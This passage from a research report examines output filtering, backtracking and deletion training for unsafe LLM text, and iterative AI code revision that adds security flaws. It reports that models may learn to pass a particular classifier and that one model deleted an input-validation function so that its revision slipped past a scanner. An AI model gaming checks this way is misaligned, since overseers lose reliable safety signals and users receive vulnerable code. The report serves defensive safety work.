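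Refilling the gap in the letter also gains nothing, because the threats should be missing. This differs from the library problem, where a missing profit figure is a failure.

Harmful passages can also appear in answers to harmless requests. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (Sel, Keshava and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of pages of correct code with one offensive comment. The user wants the code, and the model can replace the comment without producing harmful text again.

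### Why another attempt can raise the harm rate

Suppose that a filter catches 95% of harmful passages, wrongly removes 5% of harmless ones, and always gives the same verdict on the same text. This table compares filtering once with refilling every gap, under the original request, until something passes:

| Harmful drafts | Harmful passages delivered, filtering once | Harmless passages delivered, filtering once | Blanks, filtering once | Harmful passages delivered, refilling until something passes |
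|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3% | 38% | 59% | 7.3% |
| 2% | 0.1% | 93.1% | 6.8% | 0.1% |

The last column gives the limit for repeated verdicts. When 60% of drafts are harmful, 7.3% of those that pass the filter are harmful (3 of every 41). When only 2% of drafts are harmful, most of the removed passages are harmless, so refilling mainly restores good text.

The 7.3% figure assumes that every request has the same 60% chance of a harmful draft. If 60% of requests always produced a harmful draft and the rest never did, a loop with no limit would eventually deliver harmful text for all of that 60%. Stopping after three attempts would limit this to 8.6% of all requests.

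Real models fall between these extremes. In *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety*, Zhang, Chi and colleagues (2024) tested a version of Llama 3 8B with ordinary safety training on 1,033 harmful prompts. With one random sample per prompt, 14.4% of answers were unsafe. With ten samples, at least one answer was unsafe for 66% of prompts. That figure would have been 79% if every prompt had carried the same risk, and 14.4% if the same prompts had always failed. The risk was therefore spread over many prompts, and each new draft was another chance of an unsafe answer.

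A 95% detection rate is plausible for easy cases. In *LLM Self Defense*, Helbling, Phute and colleagues (2023) asked four models to classify 20 harmful and 20 harmless texts. Claude caught 19 of the harmful texts and GPT-3.5 caught 18, both without a false alarm, while Llama 2 flagged about a quarter of the harmless texts when a refusal to judge counted as a flag. With so few examples, Claude's true detection rate could be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove under cryptographic assumptions that for some models and some kinds of harm, no efficient output filter can tell harmful answers from harmless ones.

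### Refusing, leaving a gap or changing the instruction

After the filter flags a passage, the user or operator can withhold the whole answer, deliver it without the passage, or ask for a replacement using a different instruction.

When harmful text runs throughout an answer, withholding the whole answer is much safer than deleting only the flagged passages. Suppose a filter misjudges 5% of passages, its mistakes are independent, and an answer contains five harmful passages. If the filter deletes only what it flags, at least one harmful passage gets through 23% of the time. If any flag blocks the whole answer, harmful text gets through only when the filter misses all five passages, which happens about three times in ten million. But the same rule would also block 23% of answers with five harmless passages, whereas deleting flagged passages would remove only 5% of the passages in those answers.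 Real filters' mistakes tend to be correlated, so blocking the whole answer would be less safe than this calculation suggests.

Changing the instruction removes the demand for harmful content. For the letter, the new instruction could be to write a polite request that the neighbour turn the music down. Suppose this lowers the share of harmful drafts from 60% to 2%. Refilling the 59 gaps in every hundred passages then adds less than 0.1 harmful passages, so the total is about 3.1% instead of 7.3%, and nearly all of the remaining harmful passages got through in the first pass.

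*Bergeron* (Pisano, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which a second model reads the prompt before the first model answers. If the second model finds something dangerous, it adds a warning to the prompt, presented as the voice of the first model's conscience. It then checks the answer and rewrites any unsafe parts itself, instead of asking the first model to replace them. Pisano and colleagues also outline a version that would check and correct the text repeatedly during writing, but they didn't test it.

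No published experiment seems to have compared refusing, re-prompting with a changed instruction, and leaving a gap where the text was removed, all on the same requests. The arithmetic favours refusing when the purpose of the request is harmful, and changing the instruction when the purpose is acceptable but the model handled it badly. Leaving a gap is best when the rest of the answer is useful without the missing passage.

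### Methods that remove or rewrite unsafe text

Early methods relied on critique and revision, as Bergeron does. Zhang and colleagues note that developers can also train the model on the feedback, citing Constitutional AI (2022) as an example. *RAIN* (2023) does not change the model's weights. It treats possible continuations as branches of a tree and alternates between searching forwards and rewinding, so it can abandon a bad continuation before the answer is complete.

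More recent methods train the model to recognise its own unsafe text. Zhang and colleagues taught models to write a special reset marker after an unsafe opening and then start the answer again. A program deletes everything up to the marker before the user sees the answer. Llama 3 8B reset on only 0.2% of harmful prompts after training to imitate examples of this, and on 49.9% after further training on pairs of better and worse answers.

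Sel and colleagues trained models to delete only the unsafe part of an answer. They inserted harmful segments into good answers and taught the model to name the type of harm, state how many tokens to remove, and continue from the text before the harmful segment. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a separate critic model judged each result. An answer earned 1 point if it was safe from the start or if the model had repaired it well. It lost 1 point for harm left in place, 0.5 for an unnecessary deletion and 0.2 for a failed repair.

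The results for harmful requests, with a score for general ability, were:

| Method and model | Unsafe answers, comparison model | Unsafe answers, with deletion | Ability score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2 2B | 10.8% | 6.1% | 5.20 → 4.96 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 5.2% | 1.5% | 6.68 → 7.12 |
| Sel and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 28% | 2% | 70.6% → 70.7% |
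| Sel and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | 27% | 1% | 66.3% → 66.6% |

The first two ability scores come from MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and the last two from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. The two pairs of experiments used different prompts, so they don't show which method is safer.

Zhang and colleagues used a classifier called Llama Guard 2 both to select the safety examples for training and to judge the models' answers, so the models may have learned to pass that classifier's checks in particular. The gains shrank under deliberate attack. Depending on the attack and the model, 50% to 85% of attacks succeeded against the comparison models, and 3% to 60% succeeded against the models that could reset.

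Resetting takes time. On the harmful prompts, users of the Llama model waited about a second longer for the first useful word, and the system produced about 12% less useful text per second. Many of the resets were unnecessary. Making the models slightly less likely to produce the reset marker removed most of this slowdown with little loss of safety. On ordinary prompts, the models almost never reset.

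Training was the most compute-intensive part of Sel and colleagues' method, taking about 800 GPU hours per model. The result didn't depend on a highly accurate critic, since replacing one that was about 98% accurate with one that was 82% accurate raised the rate of unsafe answers only from 1–2% to 2–4%.

Sel and colleagues tested how much the ability to delete mattered in one model. The original model gave unsafe answers to 24% of the harmful queries, and the fully trained model did so for 1%. Blocking deletion in the trained model raised its unsafe answer rate to 18%, while blocking it only in the middle of answers raised the rate to 7%. Deletion therefore seems to account for most of the improvement, although a model trained to rely on deletion may do unusually badly without it.

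The stable MMLU scores are weak evidence that the models stayed helpful, because models rarely have a reason to delete anything when answering knowledge questions. Sel and colleagues found that a model trained on the data for an earlier deletion method won only 28.2% of comparisons with an ordinary model on chat queries, although that method's developers had reported no loss on mathematics benchmarks. A model trained on the new data won 49.4% before reinforcement learning.

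Unlike the re-prompting loop, these methods change the model's weights, and they hide the unsafe text from the user but leave it in the model's context. Zhang and colleagues suggest that seeing the unsafe text can help the model write a safer replacement. The "starter work" prompt omits the removed text, so these harm rates can't be used to predict its effect.

### Security flaws in repeatedly revised code

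The best evidence on how repeated revision affects harm comes from code, because a scanner or a reviewer can count security flaws after each round. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs that tools and experts had found free of flaws. GPT-4o revised each program ten times under each of four kinds of request: more speed, more features, better security, or unspecified improvement. The average number of flaws per program was 2.1 in the early rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three.

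Requests for features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed led to 124, and even requests for better security led to 38. In one program, the model removed a bounds check in the first round to make the code faster, and by the seventh round it had written a memory manager with several serious flaws. Some of the increase in flaws probably came from having more code, since flaw counts rose with complexity. The abstract also reports a 37.6% increase in critical flaws after five rounds, but the results section doesn't give the counts behind that figure.

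In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on 24 Python and Java programs, with four kinds of request and ten rounds, giving 96 chains of revisions per model. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more flaws than they started with. For three other models they counted only serious flaws, and the shares were 10.5% for GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% for DeepSeek-V3. At least 96% of individual rounds added no serious flaws, and the average change over ten rounds ranged from 0.13 more per program to 0.13 fewer. Because the count for these models was narrower, it is impossible to tell how much of the difference from GPT-4o is due to better models.

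In both experiments, the model rewrote code without being told which parts were bad. Feedback from a scanner can reverse the trend. In *Static Analysis as a Feedback Loop* (2025), Blyth, Licorish and colleagues marked a few flagged problems in GPT-4o's code each round and kept a revision only if its score did not get worse. A program that failed a test got the lowest possible score. According to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of such methods, the share of programs with flagged security problems fell from 45.05% to 13.41% over ten rounds, and the share that passed their tests rose from 36.7% to 46.59%.

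Blyth and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment with GPT-4 on the same set of tasks. Scanner feedback lowered the share of vulnerable programs from 40.2% to 7.4%, while direct prompting left it at 25.1%. The scanner's report therefore seems to have helped more than another attempt alone would have.

However, Blyth and colleagues used the same scanner to guide the revisions and to measure the result. *Beyond Passing Tests* warns that evaluating code with scanners alone overestimates its security by a factor of 7 to 21. According to *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026), most scanners also raise many false alarms, and their results on model-written code often differ from experts' assessments.

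A revision can break something that was safe, even when the average improves. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large write configuration files for cloud services, with up to five rounds of repair guided by a scanner. Across 5,968 runs, the share of security checks passed rose from 73% to 83.4% by the fourth round, then fell to 82.6% in the fifth.

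In 13.8% of the runs, or 3.3% on a stricter count, a check failed after passing in an earlier round. The two counts differ when a check applies to several parts of a file. If two storage areas are encrypted and a revision leaves one unencrypted, the first count includes the failure and the stricter one doesn't. Agyekum and Santos regard 3.3% as the defensible rate, but the storage area that lost its encryption would be less secure, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher. More than a third of the failures in the broader count disappeared in later rounds. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third round, though saving every version and keeping the best one would also avoid a late decline.

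### Judging the completed text as a whole

Like coherence, a text's harmlessness can depend on how its passages combine. One passage might name a person's workplace, another the time they leave each evening, and a third the car they drive. Each could be harmless alone, but together they would help someone follow that person home.

Deleting text can also create harm. Suppose an answer about a common painkiller says to take two tablets every four hours, then warns that more than eight a day can damage the liver. If a filter wrongly deletes the warning because it mentions overdose, a reader who follows the remaining instruction around the clock will take twelve a day. The answer is now dangerous, even though nothing left in it looks harmful.

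Chen and colleagues observed this kind of failure in code. They compared several ways of checking GPT-5-Nano's revisions and had Claude Opus 4.5 review the programs for security problems that the scanner would miss:

| Check after each round | Chains with more serious flaws, by scanner | Chains with more hidden security problems, by reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
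| Scanner | 0% | 20.8% |
| Tests and scanner | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full system | 0% | 2.1% |

Rejecting every revision in which the scanner found new flaws eliminated the new flaws it could detect, but didn't reduce the problems it missed. In one case, the model was asked to simplify a program and deleted a function that validated users' input. The remaining lines matched none of the scanner's patterns for unsafe code, so the revision passed.

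Chen and colleagues argue that the scanner made matters worse, perhaps because passing a scan encouraged larger changes. But 20.8% and 12.5% are 20 and 12 chains out of 96, and that difference could be due to chance. The evidence for their full system is stronger, with only two chains getting worse. The system lists the protective parts of a program before each revision, rejects any revision that loses an essential one, runs tests and a scanner, and limits how much code can change. With these restrictions, only 77% of the requested revisions were completed. The reviewer was itself a model, so its counts contain errors too.

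A text filter could list the warnings and conditions in the first answer and check that they remain after each round. It should also judge the completed text together with the original request. Helbling and colleagues showed their filters only the answers, and all four models missed the same harmful text. The request was clearly harmful, but the answer was ambiguous when read alone.

The critic used by Sel and colleagues is better suited to the loop because, after a deletion, it checks whether the new text is safe, coherent and useful in the context of the text that was kept. If the completed text fails such a check although every passage passed separately, the problem may not lie in any single passage. Sending the text back with one passage removed could produce the same combination again, so it is safer to withhold the answer or have the model rewrite all of it under a changed instruction.
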